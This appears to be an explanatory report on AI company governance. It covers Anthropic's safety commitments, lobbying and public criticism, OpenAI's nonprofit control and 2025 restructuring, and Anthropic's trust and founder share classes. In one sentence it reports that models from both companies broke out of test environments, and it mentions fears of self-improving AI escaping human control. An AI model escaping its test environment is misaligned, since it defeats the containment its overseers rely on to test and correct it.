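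Governments were asking for the same thing during those years. Seven companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in July 2023. The British government then asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its summit that November. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta and xAI published theirs that month, so the deadline explains their timing better than Anthropic's example does. Developers also had a common source of ideas in ARC Evals, the evaluation group that became METR, which helped Anthropic with its policy and encouraged other companies to adopt similar ones.

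OpenAI's framework is harder to explain by regulation alone, since it appeared before any law required one and its graded risk levels resembled Anthropic's. Anthropic probably influenced the content of its rivals' frameworks, but governments had more influence on their timing. California and the European Union have begun to require such documents from large developers, so a new framework is now only weak evidence that a company is copying Anthropic.

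Amodei has also pointed to research on how models work internally, which he says other companies took up after Anthropic invested in it. But Chris Olah, the Anthropic co-founder best known for this research, had already done it at Google and OpenAI.

In a more recent example, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it was giving six staff from METR, an outside evaluator, access similar to its employees' and could no longer veto their reports. About a month later, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups, including METR. The timing suggests OpenAI was responding to Anthropic, but models from both companies had broken out of test environments that summer, so each had its own reason to invite scrutiny.

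Rivals can copy weaker promises too. In April 2025, OpenAI said it might relax its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes how this could become a vicious cycle in which weaker commitments speed up AI development and the faster pace gives companies a reason to weaken them again. For a race to the top to work, companies have to keep their promises even when a competitor doesn't.

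### A seat at the table in Washington

Anthropic has also argued that a leading company can persuade politicians to regulate AI well. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls this getting "a seat at the table". This argument is consistent with a comparison co-founder Daniela Amodei made in 2022 between AI and Stripe, the payments company where she had worked. Financial rules had constrained Stripe even when it was small, and she was amazed that AI was still largely unregulated.

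In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, and thought it might make preventing the release of a dangerous model legally harder. Mowshowitz found the draft stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others. It would also have overridden many state laws, and he was not sure that passing it was better than passing nothing.

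Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic said it would revise the draft bill after safety advocates objected, so public criticism could still influence the company. But lawmakers had received the earlier version directly from Anthropic, which they regarded as the industry's voice on safety, and the critics saw it only because somebody leaked it.

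### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and announced he was leaving the industry. He was 27 and worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and accused both of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reports that more than 100 million people saw his posts overnight.

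Coxon's complaint was narrower than the headlines suggested. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, notes that he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, but did not call it fake. He said researchers could see the danger but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. Anthropic's first premise relies on the same belief. Coxon thought private companies should not make such a decision alone.

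Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Coxon left Anthropic after only four months, two months before he would have received any of its shares. He gave up money to leave, which makes it hard to dismiss his warning as marketing. He owned a stake in OpenAI, but he had criticised that company just as strongly. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but he feared that it would, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also thought "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people justify pushing ahead. His account is therefore better evidence of how people inside the company reason than of any wrongdoing.

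Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him the next day. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but wrote that it did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was not clearly on track to have one. He later clarified that he considered today's models low risk and was worried about future systems that repeatedly improve themselves, according to The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message*.

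In 2023 Anthropic said it should act as though the worst case might be true until it had good evidence otherwise. More than three years later, Hubinger, its head of alignment science, did not think the company was clearly on the way to a solution, and it was still building stronger models. His statement doesn't prove that the problem is unsolvable, and Anthropic's leaders can reply that they called for a coordinated slowdown in June, which is one way of sounding the alarm.

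### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety and a broad group of critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Besides accusing Anthropic of racing to build recursively self-improving AI that it says could concentrate power and escape human control, they made three charges:

- It uses "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public".
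- It has "quietly weakened its safety pledges".
- It has "lobbied for self-serving regulation".

They concluded that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and urged people to oppose what they called a "reckless attempt to amass power", which they thought the company was presenting as a service to humanity.

Anthropic told investors in its filing that its business depends on having AI help build AI, which supports the accusation of racing. The leaked bill gives some support to the lobbying charge, though it is debatable whether Anthropic wrote it out of self-interest. Anthropic announced the February change, so "quietly" describes it poorly, but critics complain that the company gave less notice of several earlier changes. The branding charge is the hardest to judge, because a company that sincerely cared about safety would also mention it to investors and job applicants.

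The signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel-winning economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics. Nate Soares, whose Machine Intelligence Research Institute has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, signed, as did leaders of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt AI development. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, also signed. Some safety groups were reportedly afraid to sign.

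*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a statement by Dan Hendrycks, the Center for AI Safety's director: "People in this coalition disagree on almost everything." Their disagreement makes the list of signatories an impressive sign of distrust but a less useful guide to what Anthropic should do, since PauseAI and Verdon would want opposite changes. A few signatories also have commercial reasons to distrust the company. Thomas Wolf's Hugging Face depends on developers sharing their models openly, which Anthropic doesn't do, and Igor Babuschkin runs his own AI company.

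The next day, more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco, and Coxon spoke to them. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan (2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*) that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". They could mean that it is more reckless than its rivals, or only that it is more likely to reach dangerous AI first. The first would be a claim about e in the inequality, and the second a claim about q. Someone who holds the second view could still prefer Anthropic to lead.

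An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company had sought a race to the top by showing that it could build AI carefully and succeed commercially, and that it remained true to its vision. Its commercial success is no longer in doubt. The spokesperson did not explain how trying to reach recursive self-improvement first would make it safer, given that the company fears it.

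## Nonprofit control of OpenAI, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI's founders put their capped-profit company under a nonprofit because they expected investors to press for profit. Shareholders can normally replace a company's directors, but OpenAI's directors ran a charity, and investors could not vote them out. The directors could dismiss the chief executive, turn down a profitable contract or hold back a model.

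Altman described this design to a Senate hearing in May 2023. He listed five safeguards: the nonprofit's control, the profit cap, a majority of independent directors, the directors' legal duty to the mission, and the nonprofit's right to govern any AGI that OpenAI built. Critics later cited this list against him in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025). A month after the hearing, he told a Bloomberg conference that the board could fire him and that this was important.

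A board that doesn't answer to shareholders can also do its job badly without anyone removing it. The main check on American charities is the state attorney general, who can sue directors for neglecting the charity's purpose but rarely follows their day-to-day decisions.

### Five days in November 2023

By autumn 2023, three departures had reduced the board to six people. On Friday 17 November, four of them dismissed Altman: Sutskever, the policy researcher Helen Toner, the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora. They also removed Brockman as a director. The bylaws let a majority act without warning, so the four told Altman only minutes beforehand and gave Microsoft little notice.

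The directors announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with them, but gave no examples. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which draws on a book by journalist Keach Hagey, later described one from winter 2022. Altman told the board that a safety committee run jointly with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4, and Toner later learned that it had approved only one. In 2024 Toner added that Altman had withheld information about ChatGPT's release and had misinformed the board about OpenAI's safety procedures. If she is right, the directors were in a weak position before they tried to use their power, because they relied on the chief executive to tell them what needed overseeing.

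Over the weekend, Microsoft and the investment firm Thrive Capital pressed for Altman's return. By Saturday, some employees were considering resigning, according to a timeline from the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. Talks with Altman failed, and late on Sunday the board appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Shear denied that the board had dismissed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. The crisis therefore tested the board's power to dismiss a chief executive without testing whether it would give up profit to prevent a danger.

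On Monday, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that he had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI research team. The same day, 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it and apologised for his part in the dismissal. The board had meanwhile approached Dario Amodei about becoming OpenAI's chief executive and merging the company with Anthropic, but he declined.

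Altman and the board reached a deal late on Tuesday. He returned under a new board of three: D'Angelo, the economist Lawrence Summers, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, who became chair. Metz (2023) reported a week later that Microsoft would join as a non-voting observer. The law firm WilmerHale investigated and concluded in March 2024 that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", and he rejoined the board.

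### Why legal power was not enough

The directors had the right to remove Altman, and no court overturned his dismissal. They took him back because OpenAI couldn't operate without the employees who were about to leave.

An employee who threatens to resign usually risks losing their salary and any shares they haven't sold. Nadella removed much of that risk by guaranteeing a job to anyone who wanted to leave. Fortune (2023) argued that this guarantee had forced the board to give in. Marc Benioff of Salesforce also offered to match the pay of any OpenAI employee who joined his company.

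The staff also had money at stake in OpenAI. Thrive was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion, and The Information reported that the dismissal put the sale at risk. It went ahead after Altman returned. A group of nonprofits and labour leaders later attributed the staff's support for him to their financial stakes. OpenAI's lawyers called this an "outrageous claim" in the company's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). Nobody can tell how much each motive mattered to the 745 people who signed. Many probably admired Altman, and the board had given them almost no reason to think he had done anything wrong, but even employees indifferent to him had a good financial reason to sign.

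Microsoft could also withhold much of its $10 billion investment, since Semafor reported that it had so far paid only a fraction, and much of the total was to come as computing credits. It had a licence to OpenAI's technology, so it could have continued the work itself if it had the staff. The New York Times reported that when executives warned that OpenAI might collapse, Toner replied that this could be consistent with the mission. Her reading of the charity's purpose was defensible, but Nadella's offer of jobs made the threat of collapse almost useless, because OpenAI's staff could have built similar models at Microsoft, which did answer to shareholders.

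Defenders of nonprofit control can blame the directors rather than the nonprofit structure. If the directors had published their evidence on the first day, more of the staff might have accepted the decision. But OpenAI would still have needed Microsoft's computing power, and any later board would know how the first attempt had ended. OpenAI argues that the nonprofit emerged stronger, with five new independent directors within months, a stricter policy on conflicts of interest and a whistleblower hotline. These changes should give the board better information, but they don't make it less dependent on staff and investors.

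### Funding that depended on a new structure

Investors soon wrote their demands into funding agreements. In October 2024, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. According to press reports, the investors could ask for their money back if OpenAI didn't become a more conventional for-profit company within two years. In March 2025, the Japanese investment group SoftBank agreed to provide or arrange up to $40 billion, falling to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. SoftBank approved the last $22.5 billion of its own share in October, still on condition that OpenAI completed the restructuring, according to SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025).

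OpenAI's lawyers confirmed this pressure in their May 2025 letter to California's attorney general, which the newsletter Obsolete obtained. They wrote that many potential investors had declined because OpenAI couldn't offer them ordinary shares, and that the investments it did secure were "conditioned on near-term structure changes". They compared OpenAI with Meta, which planned to spend up to $65 billion on AI that year, and Google, which planned to spend $75 billion.

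The lawyers wanted the state to approve the restructuring, so they had reason to make OpenAI's need sound urgent. Their claim that GPT-3 cost billions of dollars to develop is also hard to reconcile with outside estimates of its training cost. But the reported terms of both funding rounds support what they said about the conditions.

Conditional funding makes it expensive to refuse the conditions. If the directors had decided in spring 2025 that the old structure served the mission better, they could legally have kept it. But OpenAI would have lost up to $20 billion from SoftBank and might have had to repay the $6.6 billion from the previous round, much of which it had probably spent. It could have looked for other investors, but they would have known how badly it needed the money.

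### The first plan and its opponents

OpenAI announced its first restructuring plan in December 2024. The business would become a public benefit corporation (PBC), and the nonprofit would lose control of the technology it existed to oversee. The nonprofit would instead own shares in the PBC, which would make it very rich, and would pay for charitable work in health care, education and science.

In April 2025, more than 30 experts, including nine former OpenAI employees, asked the attorneys general of Delaware and California to intervene (Goldman, 2025). In their open letter, the Not For Private Gain group argued that building AGI was only one way to pursue the charity's purpose, and that no amount of money would serve that purpose better than control of a leading AI company. They also objected that the attorneys general could enforce the nonprofit directors' duty to the public, whereas at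 a public benefit corporation only shareholders could sue over the balance between profit and mission, and they would usually want more profit.

Musk had complicated the plan in February by offering $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets. The board refused, but his bid made it harder to defend a low price for the nonprofit's claims on the business. A month earlier, the Financial Times had reported that the nonprofit might receive a stake of about $30 billion.

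On 5 May 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. Not For Private Gain (2025) called this a possible step in the right direction and asked for details. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, attributed the change to pressure from her and her Californian colleague, Rob Bonta, in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025). OpenAI was legally a charity, which gave them more leverage than they would have had if it had started as an ordinary company. OpenAI accepted their conditions and completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025.

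### What the foundation kept

The table simplifies a comparison in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025).

| | Structure from 2019 | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the business | The nonprofit's board | The company's board | The company's board, which the nonprofit appoints |
| What directors weigh on safety | The mission comes first | Mission and profit | Only the mission |
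| The nonprofit's stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the cap | Reportedly $30 billion | 26%, about $130 billion, plus a warrant |
| Who governs AGI | The nonprofit | The company | The company, subject to the nonprofit's other powers |

Microsoft received roughly 27% of the company, worth about $135 billion, while other investors and current and former staff hold the remaining 47%. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, also has a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* noted that OpenAI hadn't disclosed how many shares. A tenfold rise from the 2025 valuation of about $500 billion would make the company worth around $5 trillion.

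*Not For Private Gain* raises the concern that the warrant gives the foundation a reason to prefer speed when caution would better serve the public. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) presents the link to the company's success as an advantage, because more valuable shares mean more money for charity. The foundation has promised $25 billion for health research and protecting society against AI risks. But because the foundation holds these shares, the people who oversee safety have a financial interest in growth on its behalf, even if they own none themselves.

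The foundation holds a special class of shares that gives it the sole right to appoint the company's directors and lets it remove them at any time. Shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If each ordinary share carried one vote, shareholders other than the foundation would have needed about 90% of their combined shares to remove a director against the foundation's wishes when the restructuring closed, so Microsoft alone could have blocked the removal. If OpenAI sells new shares and the foundation's stake falls to 20%, that figure drops to about 83%.

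The attorneys general required the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when making safety decisions. Under the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, the machine learning professor Zico Kolter, can attend the company's board meetings but cannot be a company director. OpenAI must also give the state 21 days' notice before the foundation agrees to a change of control or a significant reduction in its rights.

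These powers are real and give OpenAI a fair reply to critics who say it abandoned nonprofit control. Few companies have a safety committee that can stop a product against management's wishes, let alone one whose authority rests on agreements with two states. Even Not For Private Gain, which thinks the restructuring ran against OpenAI's mission, called the outcome a substantial improvement on the first plan.

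Using these powers would be harder. When the restructuring closed, every foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board, so overruling the company would have required most of them to go against a board they served on. The agreement gave OpenAI a year to have a second director serve only on the foundation's board. Directors on both boards must take annual training on their duty to the mission, and the company's compliance chief helps provide it. The committee members are also part-time directors overseeing thousands of employees, and Not For Private Gain urged OpenAI to give them full-time staff and outside experts.

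The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, called the foundation's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. Altman's dismissal is arguably a counterexample, but it lasted only five days.

The nonprofit also lost its right to govern AGI. Microsoft's licence used to exclude AGI, so the nonprofit could have kept it off the market. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft now has access to OpenAI's technology, including any AGI, until 2032, and that an independent panel must verify AGI's arrival. In its Charter, OpenAI still promises to stop competing with a careful rival that is close to AGI and to help it instead. The company must publish the Charter as its guiding principles, but Not For Private Gain points out that the promise isn't in the company's certificate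 of incorporation, where it would be legally binding.

The states that enforce the agreement also benefit from OpenAI's growth. The first condition in California's memorandum is that OpenAI keep its headquarters there, and the preamble mentions thousands of jobs and over a billion dollars a year for the state's economy. None of the conditions limits how much OpenAI can raise or how quickly it can train new models.

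### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk asked a court to remove Altman from the board, end OpenAI's for-profit status and award damages, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. The Decoder (2026) put the value of his claim at $134 billion.

In May 2026, nine jurors deliberated for two hours and found that Elon Musk had sued OpenAI too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed Musk's claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment.

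Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. He would first have to get the finding on timing overturned. Fortune reported that the judge suggested this would be difficult because timing was a question of fact, and appeals courts are reluctant to disturb such findings. Even if he succeeded, he would probably need another trial to establish whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. Musk has so far won no changes through the courts, whereas the attorneys general got OpenAI to alter its structure in about a year without a trial.

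### The postponed share offering

The restructuring also made it easier for OpenAI to sell shares to the public, which Altman said was probably necessary to pay for more powerful models. OpenAI filed confidentially for an offering in June 2026, according to *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026). But on 11 September, three days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Altman ruled out going public that year.

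Sam Altman told Fortune that "given everything happening with safety", it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public". He also defended the OpenAI structure that investors had wanted to simplify. Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, reported him saying that OpenAI had put up with the structure because the company might need to make decisions that were not obviously in its shareholders' interest. Berkowitz and Phifer (2026), in *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*, reported that he was "happy" to do the safety work as a private company.

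Safety can't be the whole explanation, because The New York Times had already reported in June that OpenAI was leaning towards waiting until 2027. Musk's SpaceX had just raised $85 billion in its own offering, and its shares had jumped and then fallen sharply. Markets were also unsettled, and the war with Iran later made them worse. Altman may therefore have had a commercial reason to wait even before September, when events gave him a stronger reason.

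The decision is also weak evidence for nonprofit control, because Altman didn't say the foundation had asked for it. By waiting, OpenAI avoids having public shareholders who watch its results every quarter, but it still needs private investors. It remained private in early December 2026, when Anthropic's shares had been trading for just over two weeks.

### Foundation-owned companies in Denmark

Foundations in Denmark have for decades controlled large businesses, including the brewer Carlsberg, the shipping group Maersk and the drug maker Novo Nordisk. Steen Thomsen and colleagues compared such companies with other Danish firms in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018). The foundation-owned companies replaced their managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer. Some of the difference may arise because founders are more likely to leave a foundation a healthy business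 than a failing one.

In *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (2013), Hansmann and Thomsen examined 113 Danish foundation-owned companies and found that they did better financially when the foundation's board was more separate from the company's management. OpenAI chose overlapping boards, which it defends as a way to avoid "fragmented governance". The study's result concerns profits, so it doesn't prove that separate boards would make OpenAI safer, but it suggests that a foundation's board can be separate from management without ruining the business.

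Danish foundations can also win a fight with a company's board. In October 2025, most of Novo Nordisk's directors agreed to leave after a dispute with the Novo Nordisk Foundation, which owned a little over a quarter of the shares but controlled about three quarters of the votes. The foundation wanted faster change because the company was falling behind an American rival in weight-loss drugs. Because the foundation was trying to make the business more competitive, the company's staff and other investors had less reason to resist than OpenAI's did in 2023.

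Novo Nordisk also earned large profits and didn't need new investors every year, whereas OpenAI had to keep raising money from investors who could ask for a different structure in return. Nonprofit control is therefore likely to be weakest at a frontier company, even if the directors are honest and the legal documents are strong.

OpenAI's nonprofit status still made a difference, mainly because it gave two attorneys general the authority to object. They preserved the directors' veto over releases, which the first plan would have removed, but they could not give the directors the independence to use it. A lab that wants its board to be able to stop a release would have to secure that independence before accepting investment. It could do this by buying computing power from several suppliers, refusing funding that depends on a change of control, and avoiding licences that would let an investor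 hire its staff and continue the work without the lab. These steps would make capital harder to raise or more expensive.

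## Anthropic's public benefit charter, trust and founder shares

Anthropic's founders also wanted a board that could resist investors, but they didn't put a charity in charge. They registered the company in Delaware as a public benefit corporation, and in 2023 they gave a trust with no financial stake the right to eventually elect most of the directors. Before selling shares to the public in November 2026, they gave themselves just over half the votes on most other matters. Outside shareholders now have very little formal power over Anthropic, but it is less clear who has power over the founders.

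### What directors of a public benefit corporation must do

Anthropic's directors must weigh the interests of stockholders, the interests of the people the company affects, and a public benefit that the company defines as "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity".

Delaware law doesn't specify how much weight directors must give each of these interests. Directors meet the duty if they inform themselves, have no personal interest in the outcome, and avoid a decision that nobody of ordinary, sound judgment would approve. Suppose Anthropic's safety staff want three more months to test a model that would earn $2 billion in that time. The directors could justify waiting by citing the public benefit, or justify releasing the model by citing the interests of stockholders and the customers it would help. Either decision would probably survive a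 lawsuit, so the duty allows directors to delay a release but hardly ever requires them to.

The permission matters most when shareholders want something that the directors think is harmful. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, who argues that Elon Musk offered so much more than Twitter was worth in 2022 that its directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they thought he would run it unfairly. A public benefit charter is meant to let directors refuse such an offer without breaching their duties.

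Only stockholders can sue over how the directors balance profit against the public's interests. In a listed company, they need 2% of the shares or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. At the $1.5 trillion valuation expected before Anthropic's offering, 2% would have cost $30 billion, so the $2 million threshold lets many more investors sue. But a stockholder who wanted more caution would still have to show that no sensible board could have made the same decision. Someone harmed by a model can bring an ordinary claim, such as negligence, but can't sue the directors for weighing the public's interests badly.

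Anthropic's charter does have legal force, unlike the motto "Don't Be Evil", which Google featured in its 2004 prospectus, as Ortutay recalls.

A public benefit corporation can also turn itself into an ordinary company. Until 2020, Delaware required holders of two-thirds of the voting shares to approve the change. Now the directors propose it and a simple majority can approve it, unless the company's charter requires more. Under that default rule, Anthropic's founders could supply the majority themselves, so only the directors could block the change.

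### The trust as designed in 2023

Anthropic had decided by 2023 that public benefit status was not enough. It pointed out that only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors, so a board that is allowed to consider the public interest still answers only to investors. So it created what it called "a different kind of stockholder".

The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) has seats for five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic. It is a purpose trust, which means it exists to pursue an aim, in this case the same as the company's, rather than to look after property for particular people, as most trusts do. Its Class T shares carry the right to elect and remove some of the directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, three lawyers who helped to design the trust, explained that the trustees would elect one of five directors at first, then two and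 finally three, as time passed or Anthropic raised more money. Anthropic promised them a majority within four years. It phased in their power because it thought a young company worked better with fewer people to consult, and because it wanted time to correct mistakes in the design.

Anthropic's board chose the first trustees after a year-long search. They were Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher; Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND research institute; and three leaders of charitable organisations. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, but they must first consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive. They may ask the company for any information they reasonably need, though they have to know what to ask for. Anthropic can refuse for reasons such as protecting customers' confidential information or avoiding a clearly unreasonable expense.

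Anthropic wanted the trustees to think about extreme events, and to make sure that its leaders had reason to test models for catastrophic risks even when this meant losing the chance to be first to market. It did not expect them to intervene in everyday decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. The trustees also had a right to advance notice of certain major actions, which could give them time to press their directors to object but did not give them a veto.

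Morley and colleagues described three ways to change the trust or its powers:

1. The trustees and the stockholders agree.
2. The trustees and the directors agree, which was possible only until the trustees could elect most of the board.
3. A large enough majority of stockholders makes the change without the trustees.

Anthropic called the last route a "failsafe". The majority it required grew as the trustees gained power, but neither Anthropic nor its lawyers gave the percentages when they described the plan.

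### Early doubts about its power

In 2024, critics on forums popular with safety researchers suggested that the trust might be powerless. If a few big investors could reach the unspecified majority needed to take away the trustees' powers, the trustees might avoid upsetting them, even if the investors never held a vote.

The critics also disliked a clause that lets the company and some long-standing stockholders enforce the trust in court. A purpose trust has no beneficiaries to complain if the trustees neglect their duty, so someone else needs this right, and the clause may be routine. But it gives the job of holding the trustees to humanity's interests to the people the trustees are supposed to restrain. By contrast, two attorneys general oversee OpenAI's nonprofit.

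When Anthropic announced the trust, it said it had included the failsafe because the arrangement was an experiment and people rarely get such a design right on the first try. Its lawyers added that stockholders needed protection against trustees who acted badly. These are good reasons to have an override, but they don't explain why Anthropic kept the threshold private.

Anthropic's charter gave the trustees more protection than the critics had expected. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous author loops (2026) examined the version adopted in September 2026 and found no way for other shareholders to override the trustees. Converting the Class T stock into ordinary shares would require the trust's consent and large majorities of several other classes. The author concluded that any override had to be in the separate trust agreement, which was not public. On 22 October, four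 days before Anthropic filed its plans for the share sale, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, also criticised the lack of disclosure of the trust's terms.

By then the trustees had the right to fill four of seven board seats, ahead of Anthropic's 2027 deadline. But Jay Kreps had left one of those seats in May, and they had not replaced him by 7 October. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by stockholders, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, who could normally break a tie. For more than four months, the stockholders' three directors could therefore have prevailed over the trust's three without changing any rule.

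### Five kinds of share

The founders had no extra votes until the share sale. In August 2026, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that Anthropic was preparing a special class of shares for them, partly to protect its leaders from pressure by outside shareholders. In September, the company asked its shareholders to approve the plan, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*.

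| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on "certain limited matters" | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
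| T | The trust | Elects and removes most of the directors | No |

The founders' votes don't depend on how many ordinary shares they own. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each founder holds about 240 million, which together make up roughly a tenth of the company. They could give away 98% of these shares and still control the general vote. Issuing new stock doesn't dilute the Class F share either, so Anthropic can keep raising money without weakening their control. The Class F share disappears only if, for 90 days, fewer than three founders remain in the company that holds it.

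Anthropic warned buyers that holders of Class A shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter", but many people bought them anyway. Lichtenberg reports that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 also had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies with multiple classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. Founder control may not be the cause, since founders of the most promising companies can most easily insist on it. Still, an investor who cares only about returns has little reason to avoid Anthropic because of its voting rules.

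### Who elects the directors

Only the trustees can elect or remove their four directors. A general vote fills the other three seats, and the founders' 50.1% of that vote is enough to elect any candidate they agree on.

If no majority of the founders agrees on how to vote the Class F share, its votes split in the same proportion as those of Class A holders, which gives the public a say. Suppose three founders support a candidate, three oppose her and one abstains. If Class A holders vote 70 to 30 against her, the Class F votes split the same way and she loses.

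Once the Class F share disappears, ordinary shareholders will elect the three directors, but they won't be able to replace them quickly. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, explains that the board will then divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms. The trust's right to a board majority does not expire. Mowshowitz therefore expects the founders to run Anthropic until enough of them have left, and the trustees to run it after that.

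He may overstate the founders' formal power. The trustees elect a majority of the board, and a board majority can dismiss a chief executive. But the trustees would have to find four directors willing to do it, and directors who dismiss a founder without the staff's support can lose their own seats, as happened at OpenAI when Altman returned.

### Who could sell the company

Under Delaware's ordinary rules, a merger needs approval from the board and then from holders of a majority of the voting stock. Suppose a larger company offers Anthropic's shareholders 50% more than the market price. If all seven board seats are filled, the three directors elected in the general vote need at least one of the trust's directors to form a majority. If the board approves the deal, the founders can approve or reject it with their Class F share. Public shareholders can therefore neither force nor block a sale.

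A hostile bidder who went around the board and bought every Class A share would own most of the company's value but have only 49.9% of the general vote. The bidder could wait for the founders to leave, but would then face a board with staggered terms and a majority elected by the trustees. The founders have often said they fear powerful AI falling into the wrong hands, and these rules make it very hard to take control of the company by buying its shares.

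Whether the trustees have a veto of their own is less certain. Bilanz says they can block important decisions, but the rights loops found in the charter were to advance notice, for example before Anthropic transferred a sufficiently capable model or a majority of its shares changed hands. Anthropic also says that Class T shares have no vote on matters put to stockholders generally. The trustees' surest way to stop a sale is therefore through their directors, whom they can replace if the directors refuse.

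### Who could change the trust's powers

A Harvard Law School paper that Fortune (2026) covered in June judged Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's but noted that a large enough majority of investors could end the trust arrangement. The paper appeared before the founders had their special share, and that share changes who could reach such a majority.

If the override counts votes like a general vote, outside investors can no longer use it without the founders, because they have at most 49.9% of the votes. The founders would start with 50.1%. If the threshold were two-thirds, for example, they would need about a third of the Class A votes, and if it were 85%, they would need about 70% of them. Critics in 2024 worried mainly that investors could overrule the trustees. The founder share would largely remove that danger, but it would also make the founders more important.

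After reading the filing closely, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. If he is right, they don't need the public's votes. It is easy to confirm that Anthropic created a separate class of stock for employees, excluded the founders from it, and gave it votes only on "certain limited matters". Such a class would make sense as a way to give employees a say in rare decisions about the company's structure. But the cover of the filing doesn't name those matters or the majority they require, so the claim that they include overruling the trust rests on Mowshowitz's reading.

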